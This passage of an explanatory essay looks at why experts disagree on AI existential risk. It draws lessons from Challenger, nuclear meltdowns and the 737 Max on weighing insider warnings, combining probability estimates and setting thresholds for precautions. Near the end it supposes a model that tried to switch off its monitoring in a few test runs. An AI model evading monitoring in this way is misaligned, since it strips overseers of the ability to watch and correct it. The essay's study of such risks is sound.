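Experts outside such groups also disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In the paper's survey, the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the research may have persuaded the others that the danger is real, or people already worried may have been the ones who read it.

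### Challenger, nuclear reactors and the 737 Max

For some older technologies, we can compare insiders' estimates with what happened. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at roughly 1 in 100,000, which would mean losing one shuttle, on average, in about 270 years of daily launches.

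Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. The 24 safe flights before it were almost worthless as evidence for the managers' estimate of the risk per flight, 1 in 100,000, over the engineers' estimate, 1 in 100. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were right, so it favored the managers by only about 1.3 to 1. The accident then favored the engineers by 1,000 to 1. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

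The managers could also have checked how often other rockets had failed. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

Engineers and managers were both insiders, so trusting insiders would not have helped NASA choose between them. The engineers worked more closely with the hardware, and the managers had a launch schedule to keep. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their own managers overruled them, and a seal failed during the launch.

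Nuclear engineers estimated their risks much more carefully. In 1975, a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined 20,000 years or so, so that rate implies about one meltdown. There have been five, not counting partial damage at some early reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

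If the study's rate were right, three or more separate accidents would happen about 8% of the time. The estimate was therefore probably too low, but much less wrong than the NASA managers'. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied American plants and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. American reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 5,000 years with one meltdown, while the study's rate predicts an average of 0.25 over that period. At that rate, at least one meltdown would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

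At Fukushima, one tsunami caused three meltdowns by cutting off the power that cooled the reactors. A calculation that treated the reactors' failures as independent would have made a triple meltdown look almost impossible. An official review had already concluded in 1978 that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study greatly understated the uncertainty in its risk estimates.

The nuclear specialists were better at describing accidents than at estimating how often they would happen. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misunderstood what was happening. Operators at another plant had made a similar mistake in 1977. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that built both reactors, then urged the company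 to send out clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

Boeing had plenty of specialists when two of its 737 Max 8 airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Not to Organize In-House Experts* argues that the company's main problem was how it used them. Drawing on investigations by the Federal Aviation Administration and other agencies, it reports that Boeing gave some key roles to the wrong people, kept some employees from deepening their specialist knowledge, and undervalued people who could oversee a process from beginning to end. The author did 15 months of fieldwork at a different aeronautical organization, so the diagnosis of Boeing depends on those investigations.

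In both crashes, software pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the design was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

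These organizations trusted expert judgment too much in some ways and too little in others. NASA ignored its engineers' estimate. The nuclear industry trusted a detailed calculation too much, then neglected a specific warning from one of its engineers. A specialist at Boeing asked a good question, but it did not lead to a safer design, and the FAA had left much of the work of approving the plane to Boeing employees. In each case, someone close to the machinery had noticed the weakness but lacked the authority to act on it.

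Disasters make warnings look more reliable than they are, because investigators search the records of failed launches but not of safe ones. Suppose engineers object to 200 of 1,000 launches, and ten launches fail, nine of them after an objection. Investigators will find an ignored warning before 90% of the failures, yet more than 95% of the objections will have come before a safe launch. Managers who remember only these false alarms will miss that the objections are still very useful, since a launch that drew one was 36 times as likely to fail as a launch that didn't (4.5% against 0.125%).

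### Acting without knowing who is right

An organization that can't tell whether to believe the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% can average them, which gives 1.7%. This is the right number if the organization thinks each group is equally likely to have judged the risk correctly.

Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is their midpoint in terms of ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 3% becomes 0.0309 and 0.38% becomes 0.0038. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives about 0.0109, or a probability of 1.1%. The choice of method makes little difference here but matters much more when opinions are further apart. For the collaboration's 20% and 0.12%, the average is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

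Many decisions don't require a choice between these estimates. Suppose a precaution would prevent a catastrophe entirely and costs one thousandth of the damage the catastrophe would do. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%. The experts' estimate, the superforecasters' estimate and both combined estimates are all above that threshold, so settling who is right would not change the decision. The estimate from the collaboration's skeptics, 0.12%, is also slightly above it.

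The threshold rises if the precaution is less effective. If it removes only a tenth of the risk at the same cost, it is worth taking only when the risk is above 1%. The experts would then approve it and the superforecasters would not, so their disagreement affects the decision. An organization can save a lot of effort by adopting precautions that are worthwhile even at the lowest serious estimate of the risk, rejecting those that are too expensive even at the highest, and debating only the rest.

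Some skeptics in the collaboration had reached a similar view. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

This reasoning can justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so the calculation has to include all the downsides of the precaution. Delaying an AI model, for example, might also delay a medical treatment or let a less careful competitor take the lead. Somebody should also be able to explain how the disaster would happen, or the organization will spend its whole budget on remote possibilities.

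*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues against relying on a single probability because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die with a star on one side that you can see and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. A risk panel could similarly report how much danger its evidence supports and how much it can't rule out. This is more honest than announcing a single figure such as 1.7%, but officials would still need a threshold for acting, and a range doesn't tell them what to do when the threshold falls inside it.

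### Which insider statements deserve the most weight

A statement is strong evidence if the speaker would be much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's new AI model has a serious flaw. The company would probably announce that the model is safe 90% of the time if it had no flaw, but perhaps also 60% of the time if it had one. The announcement should therefore lower the chance of a flaw only to about 7%. If an employee would report the flaw 40% of the time when it exists but only 1% of the time when it doesn't, that report should raise the chance from 10% to 82%.

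Insiders' reports deserve a lot of weight when they are specific, other people can check them, and making them goes against the speaker's interests. The warning about the shuttle's seals had all three qualities. It specified a part and a temperature, other engineers could test the rubber, and the people giving it worked for a company that wanted to please NASA. The Boeing engineer's question about a single sensor was also specific and easy to check. A prediction that AI will probably destroy humanity this century is neither specific nor easy to check, even when it comes from someone who has given up a well-paid job.

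A speaker's interests aren't always obvious. An industry-wide slowdown could protect a leading company from competitors who are catching up, so a chief executive who calls for one may be serving the company's interests while seeming to argue against them. A promise to delay the company's own next model, whatever rivals do, would be more convincing. Statements that serve the speaker's interests can still be true, so when a safety researcher asks for a larger budget, it makes more sense to ask for evidence than to dismiss the request.

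A vague warning can start a useful inquiry. Someone who hears one should ask what the insider saw, in which model and how often, and who else could confirm it. They should also ask what the insider expects the next model to do, and write down the answer. If an employee says that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in three of 200 test runs, an outside evaluator can repeat the runs. Theory rarely persuaded the skeptics in the collaboration, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. A confirmed result of this kind could therefore persuade people whom months of argument did not.
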